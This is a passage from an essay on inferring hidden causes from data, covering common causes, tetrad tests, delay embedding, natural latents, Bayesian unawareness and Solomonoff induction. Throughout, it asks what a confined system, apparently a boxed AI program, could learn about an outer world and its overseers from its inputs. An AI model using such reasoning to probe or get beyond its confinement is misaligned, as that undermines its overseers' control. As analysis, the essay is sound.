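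Patience would have helped most with childbed fever and the gene. The Vienna hospital had recorded deaths since 1784. The median yearly death rate was 0.8% until 1822, and deaths rose after doctors began routine autopsies in 1823. The two clinics' death rates diverged once only one clinic had staff who did autopsies. Anyone who read these records together could have suspected the doctors' hands in the early 1840s. The records would not have proved it because, as Stang and colleagues point out, healthier women may have been better at avoiding the notorious clinic. But even someone who could only observe could have learned from the change of assistants in the winter of 1846.

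Gregor Mendel's paper went almost unread for 34 years, but a reasoner that read everything would have found it. A reasoner working alone would also not have to wait for colleagues to accept its conclusions, as Semmelweis did, but it would have nobody to catch its mistakes.

Mercury is the hardest case to judge. The figure of 43 seconds was available by 1882, so in principle only an idea was missing for the next 33 years. But as *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* points out, the anomaly played no part in the crisis that led to relativity, which grew out of problems with light and electricity. Someone who thought only about Mercury, however fast, might have produced only more formulas like Asaph Hall's, with little data to choose between them.

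## When correlations reveal a hidden variable, and when they cannot

The residual in Mercury's orbit was a single number, which many formulas can reproduce. A hidden cause is easier to recognise when it affects several measurements at once, because it makes them vary together in a particular way.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the basic principle in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, three years after his death. Events A and B are positively correlated if p(A and B) is greater than p(A) × p(B), so that they happen together more often than independent events would. Reichenbach's *common-cause principle* holds that if neither event causes the other, some earlier event C causes both. C also *screens off* A from B, which means that once someone knows whether C happened, learning about A gives them no further information about B. In symbols,

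p(A and B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C),

and the same equation holds for the cases in which C did not happen.

Reichenbach imagined a touring theatre company whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives an example in which the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, or 0.17 overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears among nights with tainted food and among nights without it. The correlation shows that a common cause exists, but not that it was at work on a particular night, since there is a 12% chance that the food was fine even when both actors are ill.

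Some correlations have no common cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London are correlated because both have risen for centuries, and any two steady trends will be correlated in the same way. The usual defence of the common cause principle is that yearly readings are not independent samples from a stable distribution, so they don't show the kind of correlation the principle covers. But a confined system's inputs also arrive as a series over time, so it would have to allow for trends before it inferred anything from a correlation. Quantum physics provides more serious exceptions, because measurements on pairs of particles can be correlated even though no ordinary common cause screens them off.

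### Four measures and one hidden cause

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in Classics also tended to do well in French, English and mathematics. He attributed this to a single hidden variable, general intelligence. His idea led to a test simple enough to do by hand.

Suppose that each of four scores is the sum of a hidden cause, multiplied by a number called a loading, and some noise that affects only that score. If all the variables are on a standard scale, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlations are:

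| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Score 2 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Score 3 | | | 0.42 |

There are three ways to divide four scores into two pairs. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same result each time: 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024. The results must be equal because each is the product of all four loadings. This equality is the *tetrad constraint*. The correlations also reveal the loadings. For example, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first loading.

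Adding a second hidden cause that affects only scores 1 and 2, with loadings of 0.3 and 0.4, raises their correlation by 0.12, to 0.84. The first product becomes 0.84 × 0.42 = 0.3528, while the other two are still 0.3024. Someone who saw only the six correlations could tell that one hidden cause was not enough, and that the extra link was between scores 1 and 2 or between scores 3 and 4.

In a sample of 100 people, a correlation of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.05, so an increase of 0.12 would probably be noticeable. An increase of 0.03 would be equally noticeable only with about 1,600 people. Some second causes would not show up in a sample of any size. According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), all three products stay equal if one hidden cause affects three of the measures and another affects the fourth.

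The test assumes that the scores share only one hidden cause, that no score influences another, and that every relationship is linear. It can fail when the last assumption is false. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a single hidden cause U explains all four measures, but two of them also depend on U². If the coefficients of U are 1 and those of U² are 0.5, the three products (here of covariances) are 1.5, 1 and 1. U² is uncorrelated with U in this example, so it looks like a second hidden cause in a test based on covariances.

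Their own test allows for curved relationships. The researchers look for a function of the third measure, and another of the fourth, that respond to the hidden cause exactly as the second measure does. If there is only one hidden cause, the second measure and the two functions must all have the same average at every value of the first measure. The researchers applied this test to four tests of spatial ability and to a survey of attitudes towards four kinds of dishonesty, and both sets of results supported a single hidden variable.

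### Models that mimic a hidden cause

Data can pass the tetrad test even when there is no hidden cause. Suppose score 1 directly causes the other three scores, and its correlations with them are a, b and c. The correlations among the other three are then ab, ac and bc, so all three products equal abc. This case is easy to detect because the formula for the first loading gives exactly 1 instead of 0.9.

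A chain in which each measure affects only the next can produce the same pattern as two hidden causes. If neighbouring measures have a correlation of 0.8, the three products are 0.64, 0.4096 and 0.4096, so two agree and one differs, as in the example with a second hidden cause. A system whose inputs arrive one after another could easily encounter such a chain. It could recognise one by checking whether the correlation between the first and third measures equals the correlation between the first and second multiplied by the correlation between the second and third.

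In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, described a much more troublesome alternative. In a version of his model, there are 10,000 tiny independent causes, and the four scores depend on random selections of 81%, 64%, 49% and 36% of them. Two scores correlate to the extent that their selections overlap. The first two share about 0.81 × 0.64 of the causes, and dividing that by the square root of 0.81 × 0.64 gives a correlation of 0.72. The other five correlations are also the same as before. The tiny causes are hidden, but nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence. If the scores are normally distributed, their correlations contain all the information about how they are related, so even unlimited data on these four scores could not show which model is right.

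Models that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*, and any feature on which they differ is not identifiable from those data. Thomson's model and Spearman's predict the same correlations, so the number of hidden causes is not identifiable from the correlations without further assumptions about those causes.

*Factor analysis* extends Spearman's idea to many measures and several hidden variables, called factors. With two or more factors, there is a further ambiguity, because different sets of factors can predict the same correlations. Suppose one test has a loading of 0.8 on verbal ability and none on mathematical ability, and another test has the reverse. A researcher could also describe both tests as having loadings of 0.57 on general ability, and loadings of 0.57 and −0.57 respectively on a preference for words over numbers. Both descriptions predict a correlation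 of zero between the tests. The second description only rotates the axes that represent the factors, which doesn't change the predicted correlations.

Even with a single factor, nobody can work out its exact value for each person. In the example with four scores, the best prediction from the scores captures about 88.3% of the hidden variable's variance. The remaining 11.7% could be anything unrelated to the scores, including the reverse of what it really is. Two sets of hidden values could therefore both fit the data perfectly yet correlate at only 2 × 0.883 − 1, or about 0.77. More measures would reduce this ambiguity. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) studies this problem because factor analysis is equivalent to a very simple generative neural network and can serve as a minimal model of how such networks represent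 hidden variables.

The statistician Brian Everitt warned in 1984 against naming factors and then treating them as real things. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes him as writing that latent variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". That seems too strong as a general rule, because geneticists first knew genes only through the ratios of traits, and genes turned out to be real. But geneticists also had evidence from cells, and someone who has only the correlations should follow Everitt's advice.

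### Rebuilding a system from one signal

The tetrad test ignores the order of the measurements, which can contain a lot of information. A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging. Two photographs taken in quick succession show both.

In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens published a far-reaching generalisation of this idea. It concerns a system whose complete state is a point in a space of m dimensions and which follows a fixed rule from each state to the next. An observer cannot see the state and records only one number at regular intervals, such as a temperature. The procedure is as follows:

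1. Take d successive readings and treat them as the coordinates of a single point in a space of d dimensions.
2. Move along the record by one reading, and plot the next point in the same way.
3. Continue until the points fill out a shape.

If d is at least 2m + 1, this shape is typically an *embedding* of the original system's states, a smooth copy in which no two different states share a point. A loop of string, for which m is 1, illustrates why 2m + 1 dimensions are enough. A loop lying flat on a table may cross itself, and the observer cannot tell apart the two states that meet at the crossing. A small nudge along the table only moves the crossing, but in three dimensions a small nudge can lift one strand off the other.

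According to Stark (1999), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing*, the copy has the same steady states and cycles as the original, and nearby states in it separate at the same rate. It also follows a fixed rule that predicts the next reading from the last d. But the observer recovers all this only up to an unknown change of coordinates. A pendulum and an electrical circuit that obey the same equation could produce the same copy, and the observer could not tell from the record which one produced it.

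The word "typically" allows for some exceptions. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of air rising as it warms, has three variables, and its states form a surface with two lobes. *Generalized Theorems for Nonlinear State Space Reconstruction* (Deyle and Sugihara, 2011) shows that delayed values of one variable reproduce both lobes, but delayed values of another stack one lobe on top of the other. The system has a symmetry that swaps the lobes but leaves this variable unchanged, so its values cannot distinguish them. Adding readings of one of the other variables solves the problem. Deyle and Sugihara also recommend combining several signals when the record is short.

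### A system driven from outside

Takens's theorem assumes that nothing outside influences the system, which would make it useless for a confined system that wants to learn about the outside. Stark proved a version for systems that something else drives. The temperature x in a closed room, for example, depends on its own previous value and on the weather y, but the room has no effect on the weather:

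next x = f(x, y) and next y = g(y).

The original theorem holds for typical measurements. If the room and the weather are treated as one large system, a typical measurement would respond directly to the weather. A thermometer in a closed room does not, so the theorem does not cover its readings. Stark showed that, with some restrictions on g, readings of x alone are still typically enough to reconstruct both the room's rule and the weather's. Each group needs more than twice as many readings as the combined number of dimensions, according to *Data-Driven Modeling and Prediction of Non-Linearizable Dynamics via Spectral Submanifolds* (2022).

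Of these theorems, this one comes closest to describing a confined system. An inner process driven by the outer world can, in principle, contain a complete record of how that world behaves, even if every reading comes from inside. For several reasons, this would help a confined system much less than it may seem to.

The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To distinguish 10 levels along each of 5 dimensions, the system would have to visit 100,000 regions. With 20 dimensions, far fewer than the weather alone has, there are 10²⁰ regions, and visiting each one once at a million readings a second would take about three million years.

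Noise is also a problem, because the theorem guarantees continuity but not that distances are preserved. *Distance preservation in state-space methods for detecting causal interactions in dynamical systems* (O'Shaughnessy, Davenport and Rozell, 2023) points out that states far apart in the original can end up close together in the copy, where a small error would confuse them. Practical methods for detecting which of two systems drives the other usually rely on distances, and the paper finds that typical systems do not meet the conditions for this. Very strong driving is a separate problem, because it can force the driven system's state to become a function of the driver's. Each system can then predict the other, and nobody can tell from the data which is the driver.

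Mathematicians have relaxed the requirement that everything be deterministic. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) proves embedding theorems for arbitrary and random driving. When the noise enters the system itself, the theorem in *Delay embedding in the presence of dynamical noise* (Muldoon, Broomhead and colleagues, 1998) requires several signals instead of one.

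The timing of the readings also matters. Stark's restrictions on g exclude some cases in which the driver repeats in step with the readings. For example, someone who reads a thermometer only at noon will never see the temperature difference between day and night.

Finally, no method can recover a part of the world that has no effect on the inputs. If two outer worlds differ only in the colour of a wall, and that colour affects nothing that reaches the system, the inputs will always be identical. The theorem excludes this case as untypical, since the slightest influence would remove it. In practice, a slight influence may not be enough. If the channel rounds each reading to the nearest degree, an effect of a thousandth of a degree may vanish.

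### When two reasoners must share a hidden variable

If different hidden variables can explain the same data, two reasoners who predict equally well may understand the world in different terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one reasoner can be sure that the other has an equivalent of a hidden variable in its own model.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable that screens one off from the other, but their variables may differ. Alice wants to be certain that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be certain only if her variable is also redundant, meaning that it can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A variable that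 meets both conditions is called a *natural latent*.

The proof is short. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because once X₁ is known, it contains no further information about X₂. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂. Conversely, if X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, it is information that they share. All shared information passes through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers.

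The temperature of a gas is a good example of a natural latent. A small sample from either side of the container is enough to measure it, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in the two samples are independent. Spearman's hidden cause does not qualify when there are only four scores, because even the best score accounts for only 81% of its variance. With two sets of a hundred tests, each test having a loading of 0.7, either set would account for about 99%, and the hidden cause would be very nearly a natural latent.

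Perfect natural latents are rare, and many distributions do not have even an approximate one of any interest, so it matters how well the results survive small errors. The main theorem does survive them, but a related question took longer to answer. A variable can satisfy looser conditions without either observation determining it. For instance, the temperature of a bathroom might explain both a foggy mirror and goose pimples, but neither would reveal the exact temperature. The question is whether there is then always a coarser variable, such as "cold enough for fog", that each observation nearly determines. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published in 2025, offered a proof that there is, but the proof contained a mistake that its authors could not repair.

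In August 2026 Lorell published *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, which gives a new, computer-checked proof that the coarser variable exists and that its total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original. Other people soon reduced the factor to 96, and it cannot be less than about 1.95. If the original error is a thousandth of a bit, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of almost 1.8 bits, more than a yes-or-no variable can hold, while a factor of 96 allows less than a tenth of a bit.

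The number-sorting program, whose batches arrive more slowly at weekends, could share a natural latent with its overseers. Its January and February records would each reveal the weekly slow period. If the two months have nothing else in common, and another model predicts the delays equally well, any hidden variables in that model that explain the connection between the months must also determine that period. The overseers would call it the weekend. The program would still not know what sort of thing caused it, because a natural latent captures what two sets of observations share, and different causes could leave the same shared pattern.

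### What intervention adds

Suppose X and Z are correlated and Y screens them off. X could cause Y, which causes Z; Z could cause Y, which causes X; or Y could be a common cause of both. All three arrangements imply the same pattern of independence, so passively observing that pattern cannot distinguish them. A variable can therefore satisfy Reichenbach's conditions without being a common cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* notes.

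Someone who can set Y can tell the three arrangements apart. In the first, changing Y changes Z but not X. In the second, it changes X but not Z, and in the third, it changes both. The choice of setting has to be independent of everything else that might affect the result, so experimenters often choose at random.

The theatre company shows how much observing an illness can differ from causing one. On nights when the leading lady is ill, the leading man is ill with probability 0.073 / 0.17, or 43%. But if somebody made her ill by drugging her tea, his chance of being ill would be the usual 17%, because the tea has no effect on what he ate. Ignaz Semmelweis relied on this difference when he made the Vienna doctors wash their hands. Many things correlated with autopsies could have caused the deaths, and the washing changed only one of them.

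Intervention can even distinguish Spearman's model from Thomson's. If a pupil practised one small skill and two of the four scores rose while the others stayed the same, a single shared cause could not explain the result. Nobody could make that distinction from the original correlations, however many pupils took the tests.

In the same paper, Stark proved a second theorem for experimenters who know the state of whatever drives their system, usually because they are driving it themselves. They don't have to reconstruct the driver from the readings.

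A confined system can intervene only through its outputs, and only if its later inputs depend on them. A chess program that varied its moves could find out whether difficult positions make its opponents pause longer. It could not vary the time of day, so it could learn that they play more slowly in the evening only by waiting for evening games.

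## Whether a reasoner can consider what it has no concept for

Charles Spearman could test whether a single hidden cause explained school marks because he had already thought of such a cause and could work out what pattern it would produce in the marks. A reasoner cannot do this for a cause unlike anything it has a concept for, and there is an argument that no amount of data would help.

### The argument from Bayes's rule

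Bayes's rule is the standard account of how evidence should change beliefs. A reasoner that gives a hypothesis h the probability P(h) before seeing some data D should afterwards give it

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

Here P(D | h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and P(D) is the average of that figure over all the reasoner's hypotheses, weighted by how probable each was beforehand. The argument has three premises:

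1. Learning consists of applying this rule. The probabilities always add up to 1, so learning only moves probability from some of the reasoner's hypotheses to others.
2. A hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the rule multiplies by P(h).
3. A hypothesis that the reasoner cannot state has no probability at all, so the rule has nothing to multiply.

If all three are true, no data can lead a reasoner to a hypothesis it could not state at the start. In that case, as Gelman and Shalizi (2010) put it in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

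The third premise covers ordinary ideas as well as exotic ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* counts a person as unaware of any possibility they could not take into account when deciding, whether they lack the concept or have forgotten it. The people who decided to build Iceland's first hydropower plant, which opened in 1904, did not consider the effect of burning coal on the climate. Their decision was arguably right, though they did not know one of the best reasons for it.

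A small example shows what happens when the true hypothesis is missing. Suppose the number-sorting program, whose batches arrive slowly at weekends, labels each day (86,400 ticks of its counter) as quick or slow. It has only two hypotheses, each with a probability of one half. In both, slow days fall at random, but the chance that a day is slow is 20% in the first and 50% in the second. Both are false, because five quick days are always followed by two slow ones.

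A week with two slow days has a probability of 0.2² × 0.8⁵ = 0.0131 under the 20% hypothesis and 0.5⁷ = 0.0078 under the 50% hypothesis. Each such week multiplies the odds in favour of 20% by 1.68. The program assigns that hypothesis a probability of 63% after one week, 89% after four and 99.4% after ten. After a year the odds are about 480 billion to one, but the program still cannot predict which day will be slow next.

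Gelman and Shalizi describe the general pattern. After n observations, the probability of a hypothesis θ is roughly proportional to

P(θ) × exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)),

where d(θ) measures how far θ's predictions fall short of the truth per observation, and d* is the smallest such shortfall among the hypotheses the reasoner holds. In the example, the two hypotheses differ by 0.074 per day. The reasoner becomes ever more confident in whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth, however far away that is. If two are equally close, its confidence can swing between them forever.

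A reasoner that is certain one of its hypotheses is true would not suspect that the truth is missing from them. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, under certain conditions, Bayes's rule leads to the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses. The reasoner will apply this theorem to itself and conclude that it has no chance of being misled.

### Leaving room for "none of the above"

A reasoner can try to allow for hypotheses it has no concept for by adding a *catch-all* hypothesis, meaning "none of the above", and giving it a small probability. To update that probability with Bayes's rule, the reasoner must also estimate how probable the data would be if the catch-all were true, and the result depends on that estimate.

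Suppose the program gives the catch-all 1% and divides the rest equally between its two other hypotheses. If slow and quick days are equally likely under the catch-all, it makes the same predictions as the 50% hypothesis, and its probability falls to about 0.01% after ten weeks. If the catch-all instead assigns a probability of 1 to whatever happens each week, its own probability rises to 49% after one week and 99% after two. It would rise at least as much if the data were random. This version is also incoherent, because it gives each of the 128 possible weeks a probability of 1, when those probabilities should add up to 1.

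Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense if it means every other way the world might be. To understand it, a reasoner would have to grasp the whole set of possibilities and then take away the ones it can describe. They accept a more modest catch-all, a placeholder for whatever the reasoner suspects it has left out. The philosopher Chloé de Canson defends catch-alls more strongly, arguing that a rational agent would always keep one open.

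A reasoner can estimate how likely it is to meet something it has no concept for, and this works well when it has a record of past surprises. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating the chance that the next animal in a sample will belong to a new species, and he credited it to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught. If a naturalist has caught 200 beetles, and ten of them are the only examples of their species, the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about one in twenty. The method requires no description of the new species, but it assumes that the next catch will be a beetle. A naive confined system could use it to estimate how often its inputs will contain a pattern it has not met before. It could not use it to estimate the chance that an outer world exists, because it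 has no record of similar discoveries to count.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A reasoner can also discover that all its hypotheses are bad without having a better one. Gelman and Shalizi recommend using a fitted model to generate many imaginary data sets and comparing them with the real data. If the real data look very different, the model is wrong in some respect.

The sorting program could do this with its leading hypothesis, which predicts about 14 slow days in 70, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The program recorded 20, which is 1.8 standard deviations too many and not very surprising. But the lengths of the slow spells fit the hypothesis badly. If each day independently had a 20% chance of being slow, a slow spell would last exactly two days with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. All ten spells the program recorded lasted exactly two days, which would happen about once in 91 million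 trials.

Gelman and Shalizi found the same kind of flaw in their own models of how income affects American voting. They first assumed that the effect was the same in every state, but the fitted curves did not match the survey responses. When they let the effect vary by state, they learned that rich and poor people differ much more in how they vote in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. This model also failed when they tried to include ethnic groups after the 2008 election.

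These checks contradict the first premise, because a reasoner that uses them learns something it would not have learned from Bayes's rule. Gelman and Shalizi distinguish the "Bayesian agent", an imaginary reasoner certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, from the scientist who uses that agent as a tool and knows that all the hypotheses are false. A confined system could be more like the scientist.

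A check still does not reveal the cause of the misfit, and somebody has to choose what to check. For example, the program's data passed a test of how many slow days there were but failed a test of how they were grouped. Almost any model will fail some test given enough data, so failure alone does not indicate an outer world. The pattern of the failure is more informative, since ten spells of exactly two days would suggest a cycle to any system that could represent cycles.

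### When a new hypothesis arrives

Suppose the program does think of a weekly cycle. Bayes's rule gives no guidance about how to fit the newcomer in, because it covers only new evidence about old hypotheses. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for such cases. If A and B are mutually exclusive possibilities that the reasoner already took seriously, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same:

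P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B),

where P⁺ stands for the probabilities after the new idea has arrived. If the program gives the weekly cycle 40%, its two old hypotheses shrink from 99.4% and 0.6% to 59.7% and 0.3%.

The rule does not determine the starting probability of 40%, but in this example the choice hardly matters. The next week's observations have a probability of 1 under the weekly cycle and 0.0131 under its main rival, so the cycle's probability rises from 40% to 98%. If it had started at 1%, it would have reached 98% after two weeks. These must be new weeks, because the program devised the cycle to fit the first ten, so their agreement with it is weak evidence.

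Karni and Vierø also drop the second premise when an agent discovers that an act can have a consequence it had thought impossible. The probability of an event can then rise from zero to a positive number.

An example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani shows that even the ratio rule is too strong. You are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you think heads and a lion are equally likely. Then you learn that some of these coins have Stonehenge on that side instead. The probability of heads should stay at 50%, but the probability of a lion should fall, so the ratio changes. Steele and Stefánsson add an example from physics. Physicists had not considered special relativity until Einstein proposed it, and the new theory changed how they rated two older possibilities, that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion and that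 it does not.

Steele and Stefánsson looked for a weaker rule that would cover every case and rejected the most promising candidate, which a version of Mahtani's coin example also refutes. They conclude that the ratios between old probabilities should stay the same if the new idea has no bearing on the comparison, but this describes the easy cases more than it provides a rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, suggests two separate steps, in which the reasoner first revises its list of possibilities and then extends its probabilities to the new list.

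All of these theories start after someone has had the new idea. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a reasoner can expect to become aware of something new without being able to say what. This expectation is a good reason for a confined system to treat its conclusions as tentative, but it does not supply the missing hypothesis.

### Starting with every computable hypothesis

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff avoided the whole difficulty by starting with every hypothesis that a computer could run. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, explain how the method works. Each hypothesis is a program that outputs a string of bits. Shorter programs get more weight, with each extra bit of length halving it. The probability that a stream begins with the string x is

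M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). As data arrive, programs that disagree with them drop out of the sum.

A string of a hundred 1s shows the effect of the weighting. A fair coin would produce it with probability about 10⁻³⁰, the same as any other string of that length. But a very short program can print it, and if that program takes 20 bits, it alone contributes about one in a million to M.

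Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method makes only a limited amount of error. Let μ be the process that really generates the stream, which may be partly random, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Square the difference between the probability that M gives the next bit and the one that μ gives, and add up these squares over the whole stream. The expected total is at most

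K × (ln 2) / 2.

For a process that takes 10,000 bits to describe, that is about 3,466, even if the stream never ends.

The proof depends on μ being one of the hypotheses from the start. Its weight is at least 2⁻ᴷ, so M assigns any data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that μ does. M's total log loss, in natural logarithms, therefore exceeds μ's by at most K ln 2. The expected squared error on each bit is at most half the expected excess loss on that bit, and summing over all bits gives the bound.

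A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total. The ideal predictor should therefore be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 347,000 bits, and by 0.5 or more on at most about 13,900. At a thousand bits a second, 347,000 bits arrive in less than six minutes. But the errors need not all come at the beginning. If something new starts to affect the stream after ten years, some will come then.

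*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that the guarantee covers any computable environment. The hypotheses therefore include any outer world that a computer could simulate, even if nobody has a word for it, and the third premise no longer excludes such a world. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* appeals to this ideal of universal induction.

No machine can carry out the method. Some programs run forever without producing the required output, and there is no general way to identify them. A computer can raise its estimate of M as more programs produce that output, but it can never determine how much the remaining programs will add. There are also about 10³⁰¹⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, far too many to try. The bound shows how much could be predicted from the data, but a physical reasoner might work out far less. For example, a long encrypted message usually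 has only one key that decrypts it into sensible text, so in principle the message determines the key, but good ciphers keep ordinary computers from finding it.

A predictor that is close to ideal on average can still do badly in a particular world. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose average loss is within η bits of the ideal. The extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over all possible worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. In a single world, it can be of the order of η × 2ᴷ, where K is the number of bits needed to describe that world. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is just 30, η × 2ᴷ is about a million.

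To prove that the worst case can occur, Li and Teng constructed a predictor that matches the ideal predictor except after one unlikely opening sequence. If the ideal predictor gives that opening a probability of q, the constructed one predicts at random for the next η/q bits. This barely worsens its average performance because the opening is so rare. But in a world that always begins with that opening, its predictions are random for a very long time.

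Training could produce something like such a predictor by accident. Li and Teng note that a language model trained to predict text approximates an average over the tasks in its training data, so it may do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. For a confined system, an outer world that shows up only in occasional leaks would also be a rare case, so ignoring it would hardly affect the system's average score.

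Even the ideal predictor need not have a concept of the weekend. It gives more weight to shorter programs, and the shortest one that reproduces the sorting program's delays needs only two waiting times and a period. A program that simulated people would gain weight only if the stream contained enough other detail for the simulation to save more bits than it added to the program's length.

### Unconceived alternatives in science

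Human scientists miss hypotheses too. John Stuart Mill wrote that there are probably a thousand possible explanations that "our minds are unfitted to conceive", because nothing people have experienced resembles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes both Mill and Pierre Duhem on this point. Physicists had argued over whether light was a swarm of particles or a wave in a medium, and Duhem asked whether it could be something else, which is how quantum theory describes it.

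The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned this worry into an argument from history. Scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory when the evidence also supported a very different one that nobody had thought of, so today's theories probably have such rivals too. One of his examples is August Weismann, a nineteenth-century biologist who believed that the hereditary material breaks up as an embryo develops, so that each type of cell receives only the part it needs. Weismann did not consider that almost every cell might keep all of the material, with different types of cell using different parts of it. Biologists later discovered that this is what happens.

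An older argument holds that present theories are probably false because most past ones were. Scientific realists, who believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, can answer that present theories are much better than past ones. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that his own argument is about people, and that today's scientists are unlikely to be so much more imaginative than Newton or Darwin that they have thought of every possibility. According to Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Juha Saatsi thinks Stanford's argument is less new than it seems.

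Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber answer that communities do the imagining, and that scientific communities are now far larger and better connected. Stanford thinks they have also become more conservative. Wealthy amateurs could once pursue any idea they liked, whereas professionals depend on colleagues for jobs and grants. In one experiment he cites, reviewers rated fictitious studies of conventional treatments higher than those of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. He also cites models in which faster communication makes a community more likely to settle too early on the wrong view.

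Other replies limit the argument's reach. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the chance that a theory has an unconceived rival depends on how the community works and how long the theory has been around. If many people have looked for a rival for a century and found none, that is some evidence that there isn't one. Magnus (2009) accepts that Stanford has found something important, but thinks it justifies doubt only about some theories. *Presume It Not* argues from the history of research on heredity that biologists have long known the danger of accepting a theory merely because it explains the facts. In Pfister's summary of this history, biologists rejected Darwin's theory of heredity for lack of direct evidence, although it explained a great deal.

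The replies are fairly convincing for human science, particularly where researchers have checked a hypothesis in several independent ways. They are less convincing for a naive confined system, which has no colleagues with different training and whose channel may not allow independent checks. It could run a thousand copies of itself, but they would all start with the same ontology, so they would get through the known possibilities faster without necessarily thinking of any others.

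### Defining a term by its role

A reasoner can state a hypothesis about an unfamiliar thing without having a concept of what the thing is like. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the method in 1929. Take a theory that contains a new term, replace the term with a variable, and claim only that something fits. If T(t) is a theory about t, its *Ramsey sentence* is "there is an x such that T(x)". The sorting program could use this one:

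There is an x upstream of the input channel that is active for 172,800 ticks in every 604,800, and whose activity slows the batches.

In 1970 the American philosopher David Lewis used Ramsey's idea to define new terms. If exactly one thing fits the description, the program can introduce a name, say W, for it. Lewis later compared this to a detective who tells everyone in the drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to commit the murder. The listeners have never heard these names, but they understand them from the story and can then ask who X is.

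Scientists often introduce terms in this way, as geneticists did with "gene". If the description is too specific, the term may not refer to anything. "Vulcan" refers to nothing if it means the planet that causes the residual in Mercury's motion. If it means whatever causes the residual, it refers to the failure of Newton's law near the Sun, which is not an object that astronomers could have found with a telescope. Wolfgang Pauli's description of the neutrino was also too specific, because no particle both accounts for the missing energy and sits inside the nitrogen nucleus. Lewis allowed a term to refer to something that fits its description closely enough, and on that view Pauli was still talking about the neutrino.

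Role definitions greatly weaken the third premise. A naive system can give some probability to "something outside causes these delays" without the concept of a weekend, a person or a laboratory. It does need variables for unobserved things and some notion of one thing affecting another. A program whose hypotheses can refer only to the numbers in each batch could not express the sentence about x. Any system that can look for latent variables has at least part of what it needs.

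### What a brain in a vat can refer to

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that some thoughts about one's own situation are impossible. He imagined a world in which every thinking creature has always been a brain in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. Nobody built the machinery, which exists by chance.

Putnam held that a word can refer to an external thing only if its user has some suitable causal connection with that kind of thing. An ant that happens to leave a trail in the sand resembling Winston Churchill has not drawn him, because Churchill had no part in producing the trail. Similarly, real vats have had no part in how the brains use the word "vat". The word as the brains use it refers to vats in the simulation, or perhaps to the features of the program that produce the experience of a vat. A brain that thinks "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore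 wrong, because it is not in a simulated vat, so anyone who can think about real vats is not one of these brains.

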